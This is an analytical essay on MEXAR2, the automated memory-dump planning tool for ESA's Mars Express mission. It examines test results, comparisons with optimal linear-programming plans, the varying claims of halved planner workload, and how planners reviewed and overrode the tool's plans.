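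The number of commands was also missing from the flow model. Sending 1 Mbit from a store uses the same number of commands as sending 500, but a flow network only measures amounts. MEXAR2's two thresholds reduced the number of commands indirectly, by removing small deposits and short dumps. Tresoldi counted the commands directly instead. The thesis adds a variable $w_{ij}$, which is 1 if store $i$ sends anything in window $j$ and 0 otherwise, together with the condition

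$$x_{ij} \le c_i w_{ij}$$

The program can then minimise the sum of all the $w_{ij}$. This matches what planners wanted more closely, but requires solving the harder, whole-number problem. Tresoldi limited the stores to 95% of their capacity during this step so that the plan with the fewest commands would not fill a store completely.

Tresoldi calls the simplified dumping problem only a small piece of what the planning team had to solve. One of the largest parts it left out was the observation plan, which MEXAR2 took as fixed. In the case with the halved window, no data would be lost if the camera recorded 460 Mbit between the windows instead of 600. MEXAR2 could calculate the effect of that change if someone entered it, but it could not shorten the observation or move it to another orbit. The planners had to discuss such changes with the scientists.

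## How the plans performed on real mission data

The developers tested MEXAR2 on four periods from the first half of 2005, and none of its plans lost any data in the model. For a thesis at the University of Milan, Tresoldi later compared MEXAR2 with a rival method on other real data, and the rival needed far fewer dumps.

### Four periods in 2005

Cesta and colleagues chose periods that differed widely in how much of the downlink capacity the instruments' data would fill:

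| Period in 2005 | Days | Data generated | Downlink capacity | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 January – 14 February | 31 | 78.3 Gbit | 98.3 Gbit | 80% |
| 11 – 30 April | 19 | 71.9 Gbit | 114.6 Gbit | 63% |
| 22 May – 5 June | 14 | 22.8 Gbit | 125.5 Gbit | 18% |
| 5 – 20 June | 15 | 30.7 Gbit | 155.4 Gbit | 20% |

Downlink capacity rose from about 3 Gbit a day in January to more than 10 in June, as Mars came closer to Earth. The instruments' output did not increase as much, so in the last two periods the spacecraft could have sent about five times as much data as it had to send, which made data loss easy to avoid. The January period was the most demanding, because only a fifth of the capacity was spare on average, and that spare time did not necessarily come when a store was filling up.

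In all four periods, the plans sent all the data to Earth by the end. But Cesta and colleagues did not report how full the onboard stores got under these plans, so the stores may have had plenty of free room throughout or come close to overflowing.

The researchers ran each period twice on a workstation with a 440 MHz processor, first without input thresholds and then with them. An input threshold groups small deposits of data into larger ones.

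| Period | Average commands per day | Longest daily plan | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| January – February | 17.8 → 17.3 | 57 → 34 commands | 209 → 22 seconds |
| April | 22.9 → 22.5 | 32 → 33 commands | 323 → 12 seconds |
| May – June | 16.7 → 16.2 | 33 → 29 commands | 7 → 4 seconds |
| June | 23.7 → 20.1 | 32 → 27 commands | 22 → 8 seconds |

The thresholds made the program much faster, and in the hardest period they cut the longest daily plan from 57 commands to 34. The average plan in that period hardly changed. The whole month needed only about 16 fewer commands, but the longest day needed at least 23 fewer, so the plans for some other days must have grown. The thresholds therefore helped mainly by spreading the commands more evenly. In April, though, the longest plan grew by one command.

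That is still useful, because the spacecraft can hold only a limited number of commands waiting to run. Tresoldi puts the usual limit at 3,000 across all its activities, and one entry in a dump plan can expand into several commands.

### Loss in the model and loss in space

The plans would lose no data if the instruments produced exactly the predicted amounts and every transmission succeeded. This result does not measure how much data Mars Express actually lost. ESA later quoted its mission manager as saying MEXAR2 had "largely eliminated" the loss of stored data, but gave no numbers.

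Even as a prediction, the zero in the runs with input thresholds may be too low, because the program counts small deposits late. A store that is almost full in the model may already have overflowed on board, even if every forecast was correct. Cesta and colleagues report neither the size of the thresholds nor the peak levels in the stores, so readers cannot check whether the stores had room for the uncounted data. The runs without thresholds avoid this problem, but they produced different plans.

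None of the tests shows how MEXAR2's plans compared with the planners' own. Cesta and colleagues write that its plans were better than those from the earlier tools, but neither they nor Rabenau and colleagues compare a MEXAR2 plan with a human plan for the same days.

The data for a direct comparison between MEXAR2 and the old procedure probably existed. The planning team tested the two in parallel for three months before MEXAR2 took over in February 2005. The days from 14 to 31 January, more than half of the hardest 2005 period, came before the takeover, when the planners still relied on the old procedure. Comparing the loss, the number of commands and the peak fill levels of both plans for those days would have shown what MEXAR2 added. Cesta and colleagues mention the parallel test but give no results from it.

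The zero losses in 2005 show that MEXAR2 could find workable plans for real months of the mission, but not that the old procedure would have lost data in those months. In the two easiest periods, the old procedure may well have lost none either.

### Comparison with the best possible plans

Another way to judge a plan is to compare it with the best possible one. Righini and Tresoldi report that linear programming found provably optimal plans faster than earlier published methods. Their claim applies to the simplified problem, in which robustness is the only goal and the number of commands does not matter.

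Tresoldi's earlier thesis, supervised by Righini, gives detailed results for nine test cases that the MEXAR2 developers had made by randomly altering ESA test data. The best possible plans had an average peak of 64%, compared with 71% for Oddi and Policella's method, the combination of maximum flow and levelling used in MEXAR2. Their method matched the best possible peak on the two easiest cases. The gap was widest in a case where their plan peaked at 75% and the best possible plan at 59%.

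In one case, Oddi and Policella's plan let three stores rise above 70% while two others that were also receiving data stayed below 40%. The best plan kept seven of the nine stores in use at exactly 65%. The plans differ because levelling lowers the limit of one store at a time and can evidently stop while other stores still have unused room.

Linear programming took about a hundredth of a second per case, while Oddi and Policella had reported 21.8 seconds. Their method was by then part of MEXAR2, so Tresoldi could not run it on the same computer. But the processors had similar clock speeds, so the hardware cannot account for a roughly 2,000-fold difference.

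Tresoldi also worked out when no optimization is needed at all. Suppose every store is filled to the same fraction $\alpha$ of its capacity before a downlink window. Let $\alpha'$ be the fraction they would all reach after the dumps and the next deposits, if the data were spread evenly. When there is more data on board than the window can carry, an even spread is possible only if every store $i$, with capacity $c_i$ and new data $d_i$, satisfies

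$$\alpha' - \alpha \le \frac{d_i}{c_i} \le \alpha'$$

If a store receives more than the upper limit, it ends up too full even if the spacecraft has just emptied it. If it receives less than the lower limit, it ends up emptier than the rest, and the spacecraft cannot move other stores' data into it. A large camera file can put the camera's store above the upper limit and, at the same time, put the store of an instrument that produces little data below the lower limit.

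In each of the nine cases, a simple formula was enough for 76% to 93% of the windows. Tresoldi's quick method used the formula for those windows and linear programming for the rest. Because it treated each window separately, it could not guarantee the best overall plan, but its average peak of 67% was still lower than Oddi and Policella's.

### The fuller problem

Tresoldi then compared MEXAR2 itself with a more realistic model, using real data for nine overlapping periods of 2 to 31 days. The model's objectives, in order of priority, were to leave as little data on board as possible at the end, use as few dumps as possible, and lower the peak.

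The rival method needed about 41% fewer dumps on average. The peaks were mostly almost identical, at about 95%, as in the 31-day period, but two shorter periods were exceptions:

| Period | Dumps, rival method | Dumps, MEXAR2 | Peak, rival method | Peak, MEXAR2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 25 | 47 | 95.0% | 78.8% |
| 21 days | 220 | 385 | 95.0% | 99.4% |
| 31 days | 291 | 577 | 95.0% | 94.6% |

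No science store reached its capacity in any of the plans, so none predicted any data loss. For the two-day period, the rival method's plan used 22 fewer dumps than MEXAR2's but was less safe, because it filled one store to 95% of capacity while MEXAR2's filled none above 80%. A planner could reasonably have preferred either plan.

MEXAR2's 21-day plan was longer and less safe than its rival. At a peak of 99.4%, a store overflows if it holds 0.6% more than forecast, and some instruments' output could be off by 10% or more. Suppose a 1 Gbit camera file arrived at the peak in one of the largest stores, which held 4 Gbit, and was 10% bigger than expected. Only 24 Mbit would be free for the extra 100 Mbit, so the camera would overwrite 76 Mbit of older images. The rival plan would have 200 Mbit free and lose nothing. In a 1.5 Gbit store, though, even the rival plan would have only 75 Mbit free,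 too little for the extra 100 Mbit. A file that is larger than expected does no harm if it arrives while the store is half empty.

MEXAR2 could probably have avoided that peak. Its own plan for the 31-day period, which included the same 21 days, never went above 94.6%, although the stores may have held different amounts of data at the start of those 21 days.

The settings put MEXAR2 at a disadvantage in the number of dumps. Tresoldi set it to maximum robustness, which tends to add dumps, and switched off the minimum dump duration. But the settings may not explain the whole gap, because in the 2005 tests thresholds never shortened the average daily plan by more than about 15%.

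The rival method lost most of its speed advantage on the larger cases. It reached its 15-minute time limit in four of the nine periods, with a good plan that it had not proved optimal. MEXAR2 finished sooner in three of those four, but took almost 28 minutes on the other, the 31-day period. The rival method also needed a commercial solver, because free ones failed on the very large numbers in the model.

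The cleanest comparison covers only two days. MEXAR2 used 24 dumps, and its fullest store reached 47.3% full. When Tresoldi allowed the rival method the same 24 dumps, the fullest store reached 38.5%, so in this case a safer plan was available without extra dumps.

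## What the claim of halved work measures

MEXAR2's longest run on the 2005 data took a little over five minutes. The planners' time is harder to measure. The best-known claim about MEXAR2 is that it halved their work on dump plans, but the published versions of this claim differ in what they count as work and what they compare it with.

### Four things that could be halved

The narrowest measure of work is the time a planner needs to produce one plan: choosing the settings, running the program and repeating both steps until the plan is acceptable. The whole dump-planning cycle also includes collecting the input files, checking the plan, passing it on to ESOC's planning system and redoing it when something changes. The team's total workload also includes everything else mission planners do, such as scheduling the transmission of commands to the spacecraft. Staff cost is what ESA pays for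 all that time.

Suppose five planners work 40 hours a week each, 200 hours in total. Dump planning takes 20% of that, or 40 hours, of which 25 go into producing plans and 15 into the rest of the cycle. In this invented team, halving the work could mean three very different savings:

| What falls by half | Hours saved per week | Saving in the dump-planning cycle | Saving in total workload |
|---|---|---|---|
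| Time to produce plans | 12.5 | 31% | 6% |
| Whole dump-planning cycle | 20 | 50% | 10% |
| Total workload | 100 | impossible | 50% |

The last row is impossible because the team spends only 40 hours on dumps. Even a tool that did all the dump planning would save just 20% of the team's time. A tool could halve the total workload only if dump planning took up at least half of it. It may have in early 2004, when several people worked on the dumps continuously, but the accounts of that period do not give the size of the team.

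Time per plan can also fall without reducing the planners' total hours. If each plan takes half as long but the planners make two versions to compare, they work as long as before, though they may end up with a better plan.

A saving of 20 hours a week equals half a full-time job. ESA would spend less on staff only if it employed fewer people, bought fewer hours from contractors or paid less overtime. To find the net saving, it would also have to subtract the cost of the tool. ESA paid for the development, and Rabenau and colleagues write that the planning team tested every delivery and reported faults. Donati told ESA in 2008 that the technology was "reducing time and resource costs", but gave no figure.

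### Six versions of the figure

Rabenau, who worked in mission planning, and colleagues make the most specific claim. They report a saving of about 50% "in the dump planning cycle compared to the previous implementation", which was the semi-automatic Visual Basic tool. The developers' claim is narrower. In 2006 Cesta and colleagues gave an estimated saving of 50% in the time for producing plans, and in ERCIM News they wrote "up to 50%". In *Software Companion The MEXAR2 Support to Space Mission Planners*, also from 2006, Cesta, Cortellessa and Oddi wrote only that the time had "significantly decreased".

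Two years later, ESA described the saving as a 50% cut in the planning team's workload for generating workable downlink plans. In a photo caption published the same month, ESA gave the figure as "over 50%" without naming the task. On an undated web page about the tool, ESA gives 50% twice, once for time and once for effort.

| Where the claim appears | Size | What fell | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
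| Rabenau and colleagues | about 50% | time for the dump-planning cycle | previous implementation |
| Cesta and colleagues, 2006 paper | 50% | time for producing plans | earlier practice |
| Cesta and colleagues, ERCIM News | up to 50% | time for producing plans | earlier practice |
| ESA, 2008 article | 50% | team's workload for downlink plans | "the old manual method" |
| ESA, photo caption | over 50% | workload | not stated |
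| ESA, web page | 50% | time, and also effort, for dump plans | not stated |

"Up to 50%" sets a maximum and "over 50%" a minimum, so they cannot both be true of the same quantity. The scope of the claim also grew, and a reader who sees only the caption could easily conclude that the planners' whole job had shrunk by more than half, which is far more than the planners or developers had written in 2006.

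The baseline in ESA's article is confusing too. The article attributes the earlier plans to "human-operated scheduling software", but then compares MEXAR2 with a manual method. Staff no longer planned entirely by hand when the spacecraft began its routine work at Mars, so ESA probably used "manual" loosely for the semi-automatic procedure. The choice of baseline could make a large difference. Suppose a plan took 16 hours by hand and 8 with the Visual Basic tool. If MEXAR2 halved the time needed with that tool, a plan would take 4 hours, 75% less than by hand. If it only halved the time needed by hand, a plan would take 8 hours, the same as with the tool it replaced.

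The six versions of the claim probably come from a single estimate. Cesta and colleagues refer readers to Rabenau and colleagues for a full account of the benefits, two of the developers co-wrote that account, and ESA mentioned no new study in 2008. The versions' agreement on 50% therefore adds little support for that figure.

None of the six versions includes hours, staff numbers or a method of measurement. The developers interviewed the users at the end of the project, and the estimate may come from those interviews. The version by Rabenau and colleagues deserves the most weight, because it specifies both the task and the baseline and comes from people who knew the old procedure. It is also plausible, since that procedure usually took several rounds of adjusting figures by hand. But it is an estimate by people who had helped introduce the new tool.

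### The solver and everything around it

Rabenau and colleagues attribute the saving to "a comprehensible end-to-end view of the dump activities" rather than to the planning algorithm. They include in this view a plan-display program that the developers of MEXAR2 had not written. With the old tool, planners had used a spreadsheet to display the plans. Rabenau and colleagues call the program third-party software, while Cesta and colleagues write that ESA developed it in-house.

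Other changes, such as reading the observation requests directly and running on Unix machines as well as PCs, also had little to do with the algorithm. Adding a good display and a better way of reading the requests to the old tool might have saved part of the time without any maximum-flow calculation. The solver probably helped by ending the repeated manual adjustments, but nobody has published a breakdown of how much time each change saved.

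The same developers later built RAXEM, a tool that plans the transmission of commands *to* Mars Express, and they did publish hours for this one. Cesta and colleagues estimate that it saved about four to six hours of work a week, but elsewhere in the same paper they write that it cut the hours "by a factor of 4-6". Both can be true if the job had taken roughly five to eight hours a week, though one of the figures may also be a mistake, since they repeat the same numbers.

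A second version replaced RAXEM in March 2009. In *Deploying RAXEM 2*, Bernardi, Cesta and Cortellessa write that users reported their work fell from about five hours to less than one. They do not state whether these figures are per week, or whether the five hours date from before the first RAXEM. The researchers ran each computing test twelve times and averaged the last ten runs. Both versions averaged less than two seconds per plan, so a faster solver could not have saved anyone hours. But the new version also produced the forms that operators used to send the commands, a step that had required a separate, semi-manual process. If the five hours included that step, much of the saving may have come from removing it.

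In the RAXEM papers, Cesta and colleagues report that most of the remaining effort went into checking the proposed plan, and that RAXEM saved more time in weeks with many command files and short or infrequent transmission windows. MEXAR2's savings may also have varied between easy and difficult weeks, which a single percentage would not show.

### How to measure the saving

The three-month parallel test was a good opportunity to measure the work saved, because both procedures could plan the same days from the same input files. Planners would have had to record separately the hours they spent preparing the input, producing the plan, checking it and redoing it after late changes. They would also have had to start with the old procedure on half of the days and with MEXAR2 on the other half. Otherwise, whoever made the second plan might already have known from the first where the stores would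 fill up, and the second tool would have seemed faster than it was.

The plans would also have to meet the same standard, since a plan made quickly that fills a store to 99% is not equivalent to one made more slowly that fills it only to 80%. To separate the solver's effect from the display's, some planners could use the old tool with the new display, and others could use MEXAR2 without it.

A comparison of the months before and after February 2005 would be much less reliable. Dump planning would have become easier that spring with any tool, because downlink capacity grew much faster than the instruments' output. The planners also had a few more months of experience by then.

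ESA could determine the time per plan and the length of the cycle from these records. To measure the total workload, it would need the whole team's hours over a longer period, including hours spent on any new tasks that filled the time saved. To measure staff cost, it would need the payroll and the contractors' invoices, as well as the cost of building and maintaining MEXAR2.

### Overtime and lost data

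In ERCIM News, Cesta and colleagues write that MEXAR2 eliminated the frequent overtime of the old procedure. Even if it did, the saving may have been small. A planner with 42 hours of work in a 40-hour week can avoid overtime by saving two hours, or about 5%. The higher data rates of spring 2005 could also have eliminated the overtime. Overtime records from comparable periods would be better evidence, but the article gives no hours.

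Fred Jansen, the mission manager, told ESA that MEXAR2 had "largely eliminated" data loss but gave no figures. Some exist for a later period. In ESA slides from September 2013, Cardesin-Moinelo and colleagues put the mission's data return at 98%, with less than 0.5% of the data lost in the downlink, less than 1% to problems on board and less than 0.5% to planning. At 50–100 Gbit a month, planning losses of 0.5% would be 250–500 Mbit, or at most half of one large camera file.

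These figures fit Jansen's statement, but they do not show that MEXAR2 was the cause. The slides do not mention the tool, give no figure from before 2005 for comparison, and do not explain whether overwriting counts as a planning loss or an on-board loss. By 2013, ESA had also changed how it commanded the spacecraft because of the 2011 memory fault.

Losses can also fall because the instruments record less. If planners foresee an overflow and the scientists withdraw an observation, no data are overwritten, but the scientists do not get their measurements. A fair count of losses would include observations cancelled or shortened to make room.

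### Station time and science return

Michel Denis, who managed the spacecraft's operations at ESOC, told ESA that the better use of bandwidth had freed "expensive ground station time for other missions". Cesta and colleagues explain in their paper on RAXEM that the mission's budget is charged for each hour at a station, so this would save Mars Express money. But Denis did not say how many hours ESA had released.

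The mission certainly had downlink time to release in some months, such as June 2005, when the spacecraft could have sent about five times as much data as it had available. MEXAR2's list of unused downlink time would have made it easier to see which sessions the mission could give up, though the tool did not create the surplus. Some of those sessions might still have been needed for sending commands or as a reserve.

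The number of sessions did fall in the long run, from an average of four a day, or 28 a week, in Rabenau and colleagues' description to 18 a week in the 2013 slides. That drop does not measure MEXAR2's effect either, because the sessions may have differed in length and the commanding scheme introduced after the memory fault had removed the need for daily contact.

The broadest claim is that MEXAR2 increased the mission's scientific return. Cesta and colleagues call the increase "important" in ERCIM News, and in the abstract of a 2007 article they write that the tool significantly increased the data return "over the whole Mars-Express mission duration". However, the spacecraft had been observing Mars for about a year before MEXAR2 took over. They give no figure for the increase in either statement.

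Data volumes rose for several other reasons, mainly the additional ground stations, according to Rabenau and colleagues. In May 2007, ESA's *Mars Express Status Report* linked a growing data return to the shrinking distance between Earth and Mars. The radar also began work only after its antenna was deployed in mid-2005, according to Cardesin-Moinelo and colleagues, so the mission gained a new source of data a few months after it gained MEXAR2.

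A better dump plan can raise the data return by preventing losses, but only by as much as the old procedure lost, and Donati called those losses occasional. If the old procedure lost 2% of the data, a perfect plan would deliver only about 2% more. A better plan can also let scientists schedule more observations, because they can rely on the data reaching Earth. Cesta and colleagues point to this when they write that the reliable data return enabled "a more intensive science activity on board". This effect could be much larger. To measure it, ESA would have to count the observations that scientists added, or no longer had to withdraw, because of the better plan.

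## What it meant for planners to keep the final decision

MEXAR2 saved time, but its developers did not intend it to replace the planners. They had to fit the program into the existing flow of files at ESOC and keep the planners responsible for the dump plan.

To meet the first requirement, MEXAR2 kept the file formats of the Visual Basic tool, which Rabenau and colleagues say made the switch smooth. It read the same list of downlink windows and wrote its results in a form that ESOC's planning system already accepted. But keeping the formats also meant that the observation requests still omitted the camera's second store.

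The second requirement dates from the prototype. Cortellessa and colleagues wrote in 2004 that space missions usually automated only low-level tasks and left decisions to people, and they expected staff to distrust a tool that changed this. They therefore designed one that "leaves the humans in charge of their responsibilities". For a dump plan, this meant planners could choose the inputs and priorities, force particular dumps, change the solver settings, compare plans, ask scientists to move an observation and select the plan to send.

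### A session from start to finish

A screenshot that Cesta and colleagues published in 2006 shows a session for days 156 to 171 of 2005 (5 to 20 June). Before the program computes anything, the planner enters the first and last day and then works through three panels of settings. One panel covers the size and priority of each memory store and which stores need spare room, another covers how much data is left over from the previous period, and the third covers the solver's options.

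The "Compute Dump Plan" button starts the solver, which took less than half a minute for this period. A table then shows how much data came in and went out for each store. Other buttons open the dump plan, the combined list of dumps and arriving data, and the command template for ESOC's planning system.

To check the plan, the planner can start with the statistics file. Any predicted data loss needs attention, and so does a day with far more dumps than the others. To find out when a store came close to overflowing, which the totals do not show, the planner has to follow the fill levels through the combined list.

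The list of unused windows shows how much room the plan leaves for repeating failed transmissions. The list would have been long in this June period. In the January period, spare capacity averaged only about 0.65 Gbit a day, less than one large camera file.

Planners also had the separate display program, which Cesta and colleagues describe as a means of validating MEXAR2's results. The people who wrote the solver did not write this program. Accounts differ on whether ESA or a third party built it, but both could be right if it came from another office at ESOC or a contractor there.

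That independence was limited because graphical displays could take their data from MEXAR2's combined list. If MEXAR2 had misread an observation request, a display based on that list would have shown the same wrong data volume, and the planner would have had to check the request itself to find the mistake.

A planner who disliked the result could change the settings and compute again. Once a plan was acceptable, its template went to ESOC's planning system to become a request for spacecraft operations. Planners could look ahead by computing a plan for two weeks, but the short-term plan they sent up covered only a day or two.

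### Comparing stored plans

MEXAR2 stored the plans it computed for each planning period in a table the developers called the Solution Data Base. Each line showed a plan's number, the strategy and settings used to compute it, and its scores on the quality measures. Clicking on a line opened the plan's store-by-store report. A planner could compute one plan that favoured the camera and another that kept more room free, then compare the trade-offs.

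This changed the planners' work from computing single plans to evaluating and comparing them, according to the abstract of *Software Companion*. Cesta and colleagues call the earlier task tedious and repetitive. They write in ERCIM News that planners using the earlier tools had been satisfied with a single solution, understandably, since each attempt meant another round of adjusting figures by hand.

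The choice was still limited to plans from one solver. In Tresoldi's comparison, the rival method's plan for a 21-day period had far fewer dumps than MEXAR2's and a lower peak. A planner comparing several MEXAR2 plans for those days might have picked the best of them without learning that a plan with far fewer dumps existed. All the stored plans shared the same model, so if the model left out a packet store, comparing them would not reveal the omission.

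### Forcing a dump

Planners using the Visual Basic tool had set how much data each instrument could send in a day. MEXAR2's solver took over that decision. In exchange, the planners could order particular dumps themselves, through the same event files that filled gaps in the model.

Planners could order a dump for a single day when an instrument team needed its data quickly, or a daily dump for a store that filled steadily but appeared in no observation request.

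A forced dump uses transmission time that other stores may need. In the earlier example with two stores, the first window has 220 Mbit to spare, so reserving 300 Mbit for a third store would make the other two lose 80 Mbit of data. The planner then has to decide whether the forced dump is worth that loss.

Event files could add a dump, but Rabenau and colleagues describe no way to forbid one or move it to another window. In the 2002 prototype, planners could resolve a conflict only by removing an observation from the problem, and Cortellessa and colleagues listed moving a single dump as future work. A MEXAR2 user who objected to one dump apparently had to change the conditions and recompute the whole plan, which could change other dumps too.

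Cortellessa and colleagues contrast the prototype that preceded MEXAR2 with MAPGEN, NASA's tool for planning Mars rover activities. In MAPGEN, people enter individual decisions into a plan and immediately see the effects. The prototype was closer to systems in which people guide the program's search and judge the results, and MEXAR2 largely kept that approach. Its users had more control over a plan's aims and limits than over individual commands.

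### Asking scientists to change an observation

The planners could not change the observations without the scientists' agreement. The instrument teams define the scientific priorities, as Cardesin-Moinelo and colleagues wrote in 2024, and the arrangement was similar in the early years. A planner at ESOC who saw an overflow coming could warn the scientists and propose a change.

MEXAR2 could plan many days ahead in seconds, so such warnings could come earlier. According to the abstract of a 2007 article by Cesta and colleagues, planners used it to find periods in which the instruments' downlink requests were too large. They could then negotiate with the scientists over which observation to move.

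An early warning mattered because the requests closed well before the spacecraft carried them out. In ESA's planning calendar for spring 2005, the teams finished their detailed instrument requests for the week beginning 13 March on 4 March. For the week beginning 4 April, they had until 25 March. A planner who looked four weeks ahead on 13 March would have had 12 days to get a request for that later week changed. With a plan for only the next two days, the planner would have found the same problem after the requests had closed.

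Shortening an observation was probably easier than moving it to another orbit, because the pointing plan had been final since mid-February. The developers mention these negotiations as a benefit of MEXAR2 in several papers, but their 2006 paper and their ERCIM News article don't describe a particular case or explain what happened when scientists refused.

### When some data has to be lost

The planners' powers mattered most when no plan could save everything. In the earlier case with the halved first window, 140 Mbit had to go. Suppose the new images come from a ten-minute observation, during which the camera records 1 Mbit every second. The planners and scientists then have at least four options:

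| Decision | Images overwritten | Spectrometer data overwritten | Images not taken | Fullest store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the camera priority | 40 Mbit | 100 Mbit | none | 100% |
| Give the spectrometer priority | 140 Mbit | none | none | 100% |
| Shorten the observation by 2 min 20 s | none | none | 140 Mbit | 100% |
| Shorten the observation by 4 min 40 s | none | none | 280 Mbit | 90% |

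MEXAR2 could calculate the consequences of each option, but choosing between them depends on how valuable the data are. Overwriting destroys the oldest images in the store, while shortening an observation means taking fewer new ones. If the older images show something rare, the scientists may prefer to shorten the observation, even though both options lose the same amount of data.

The first two options differ only in the priorities, which the planners could change in MEXAR2's configuration. But the instrument teams were responsible for scientific priorities, such as whether images matter more than spectra. Rabenau and colleagues do not explain who chose the numbers in the configuration, or whether the teams had a say when the planners changed them.

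Planners also have to judge how much to shorten an observation. Cutting 2 minutes and 20 seconds prevents any predicted loss but fills both stores completely. If the camera then produces 10% more than forecast, it overwrites 46 Mbit. Cutting twice as much leaves a tenth of each store free but removes nearly half the observation. A planner would have to persuade the camera team to give up images that might have fitted.

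With only two days left, neither kind of shortening may be possible. The planners then have to decide whose data to lose, unless they can find more transmission time.

### When the memory holds more than predicted

A late surprise left planners even fewer options. Suppose that, in the case with the full first window, the planner has chosen to send 420 Mbit from the camera and all 300 from the spectrometer, so that the spectrometer team gets its data early. Shortly before the commands are sent to the spacecraft, the planner learns that the camera store contains 850 Mbit, 50 more than predicted. Under this plan, the store would have to hold 1,030 Mbit, 30 more than it can, and 30 Mbit of images would be lost.

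Once the planner has entered the new amount by hand, a new run can prevent the loss in more than one way. The smallest change gives the camera another 30 Mbit of the window but leaves the camera's store full. The most robust plan sends about 571 Mbit from the camera and 149 Mbit from the spectrometer, which leaves both stores 88% full, but about half the spectrometer data on board then has to wait for the second window.

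The planner still had a real choice between delivering data early and guarding against another surprise, but only if someone noticed the mismatch in time. MEXAR2 worked from predictions and could not detect the mismatch on its own. Once the commands had gone up to the spacecraft, the next regular chance to correct the plan might be a day or two away.

### Could approval become a formality?

A planner can have all these powers and still approve whatever the program proposes. Cesta and colleagues wrote in 2006 that MEXAR2 took over "the proactive role of creating the dump plan" as well as the repetitive work. Someone who reviews a finished plan may look for mistakes in it without asking whether a different plan would be better. According to Cortellessa and colleagues, users of the prototype could already choose to take part in the planning or leave it entirely to the program.

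Planners can also have settings to change without having real control. When the developers tested the prototype on four people who knew planning software but did not work for ESA, the descriptions of the algorithms confused them and they tended to choose at random. The test is weak evidence about trained planners using the later tool, but it shows that someone can operate the controls without making a considered choice. Bresina and Morris (2007), in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations*, discuss control and awareness as separate issues in MAPGEN, and the same distinction applies here.

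According to the 2007 abstract, MEXAR2 helped planners choose the most robust plan. If they always followed the program's scores, even an informed choice may have added little, because the program could have made it for them. Their judgement made a difference when they had a reason the scores did not include, such as a team's urgent need for its images.

Users of RAXEM, the related tool for sending commands to the spacecraft, reported that nobody planned by hand any more, so they may have had less practice in spotting a bad plan. Cesta and colleagues write that these users still put most of their effort into checking the tool's proposals, but after a change they usually rechecked only the parts it affected. This is a sensible way to save time, provided a change in one part does not cause a problem in another.

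Planners could probably review MEXAR2's plans properly. At about 20 dumps a day, a two-day plan contained around 40, few enough for a person to go through. Planners also did not need to understand how the solver had found a plan to check that no store overflowed. Finding a better plan is much harder, but they could avoid a bad one without doing so.

MEXAR2 also made it easier for planners to reject a plan. When they planned largely by hand, each attempt took several rounds of work, so a planner under time pressure had good reason to accept the first workable result. MEXAR2 could compute an alternative in seconds or minutes.

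Planners could not leave everything to the program. Someone had to write the rules for the camera's second store, correct the starting levels when predictions failed, and talk to the scientists about overcommitted periods. These tasks required people who knew the mission and noticed when the model did not match it.

The planners could therefore overrule MEXAR2, but how often they did so is unknown. Rabenau and colleagues don't say how many plans were rejected, recomputed or edited, and neither do Cesta and colleagues in their 2006 paper or in ERCIM News. The Solution Data Base kept the different plans computed for each period, along with their settings. Combined with a note of which plan the planners sent and why, it would have shown whether they usually accepted the first result.

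Without such records, nobody outside the team can tell whether the planners compared plans daily or only in difficult weeks. It is also unclear whether their changes improved the plans, since a planner might have prevented a data loss that the model did not predict, or caused one by forcing a dump.

The number of plans rejected would not be enough to show how carefully the planners checked them. A very low number could mean that the plans were good or that the checks were superficial, and easy periods such as June 2005 gave the planners little reason to object. ESA could have tested the checks by occasionally giving the planners a plan with a known fault, such as a missing rule for the camera's second store, and recording whether they found it before the plan was due to be sent to the spacecraft.

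## Whether showing planners the model was enough

A planner can notice that a rule for the camera's second store is missing only if the program shows its model of the spacecraft. The developers had built their prototype, MEXAR, around showing this model. They hoped to win over sceptical ESA staff by letting them see exactly which problem the program was solving. The staff reacted well but never used MEXAR to run the mission.

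### A glass box

MEXAR came out of an ESA study that ran from November 2000 to July 2002. The developers delivered it to ESOC in May 2002, thirteen months before the launch. It consisted of a solver and an interaction module, and Cortellessa and colleagues found the interaction module as hard to build as the solver. They blamed the failure of many older tools on developers who had worked on powerful algorithms and neglected the users. Their answer was the *glass box principle*, which holds that users should see the problem, the solution and the effects of their own choices in terms they understand.

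MEXAR's solver represented the mission as resources, such as packet stores, and activities, such as observations and dumps. The interface showed the same model in three panels with a shared time axis. The top panel had a row for each instrument, with a numbered rectangle for every observation request. The middle panel plotted the amount of data in a packet store as a curve, with a line marking the store's capacity. The bottom panel showed the dumps, with grey areas where the spacecraft could not transmit.

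Before the solver ran, the bottom panel was empty and the curve could climb past the capacity line. Afterwards, the dumps appeared and, if the plan worked, the curve stayed below the line. A planner could follow a single camera observation down the screen, from the end of its rectangle to the jump in the curve and then to the dump that brought the curve back down. If the jump was twice as large as it should have been, something in the model was wrong. Following an observation this way required all three panels to scroll together, which took the developers a lot of programming.

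Cortellessa and colleagues write that the timelines were "instrumental for convincing the ESA personnel" that the solver addressed exactly their problem. This is the most direct evidence that the glass box worked, but it comes from the people who built it. They also don't describe what the staff had doubted. ESA's planners had helped define the problem, so some of them had other reasons to believe the solver addressed it. And a planner can accept that a program solves the right problem without being ready to rely on its plans.

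Planners at ESA worked mainly with numbers in spreadsheets, and the developers did not expect them to switch to graphics at once, so MEXAR also listed the requests as text and the solution as a table. The table showed how the solver had split an observation's data among several dumps and when each part would reach Earth. Planners could use the table, the timelines or both, and links between the two kept them consistent.

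### Three algorithms and a tree of plans

MEXAR let users choose how to solve the problem. A *greedy* algorithm builds one plan step by step, taking the option that looks best at each moment. *Random sampling* makes some choices at random, so repeated runs give different plans. *Tabu search* starts from a finished plan and makes small changes, using a list of recent changes to avoid returning to the same plans.

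MEXAR's solver searched for plans with a short delivery delay. For example, two observations might end just as a 100 kbps window opens, one with 600 Mbit of camera data and the other with 100 Mbit of spectrometer data. If the camera data is dumped first, it arrives after 100 minutes and the spectrometer data after 117, an average of 108. Tabu search could try swapping the dumps, so that the spectrometer data arrives after 17 minutes and the camera data after 117, which lowers the average to 67.

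A second screen, the *Solution Explorer*, kept the results as a tree. A user could save a greedy plan, improve it with tabu search, save the new version and try again with other parameters, or start another branch from a random plan. A chart of the delay for each observation request helped the user compare the plans and pick one. The developers made this screen mostly to show ESA's staff what such a tool could offer. MEXAR2's Solution Data Base later kept the basic idea in a simpler table.

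### Four people thinking aloud

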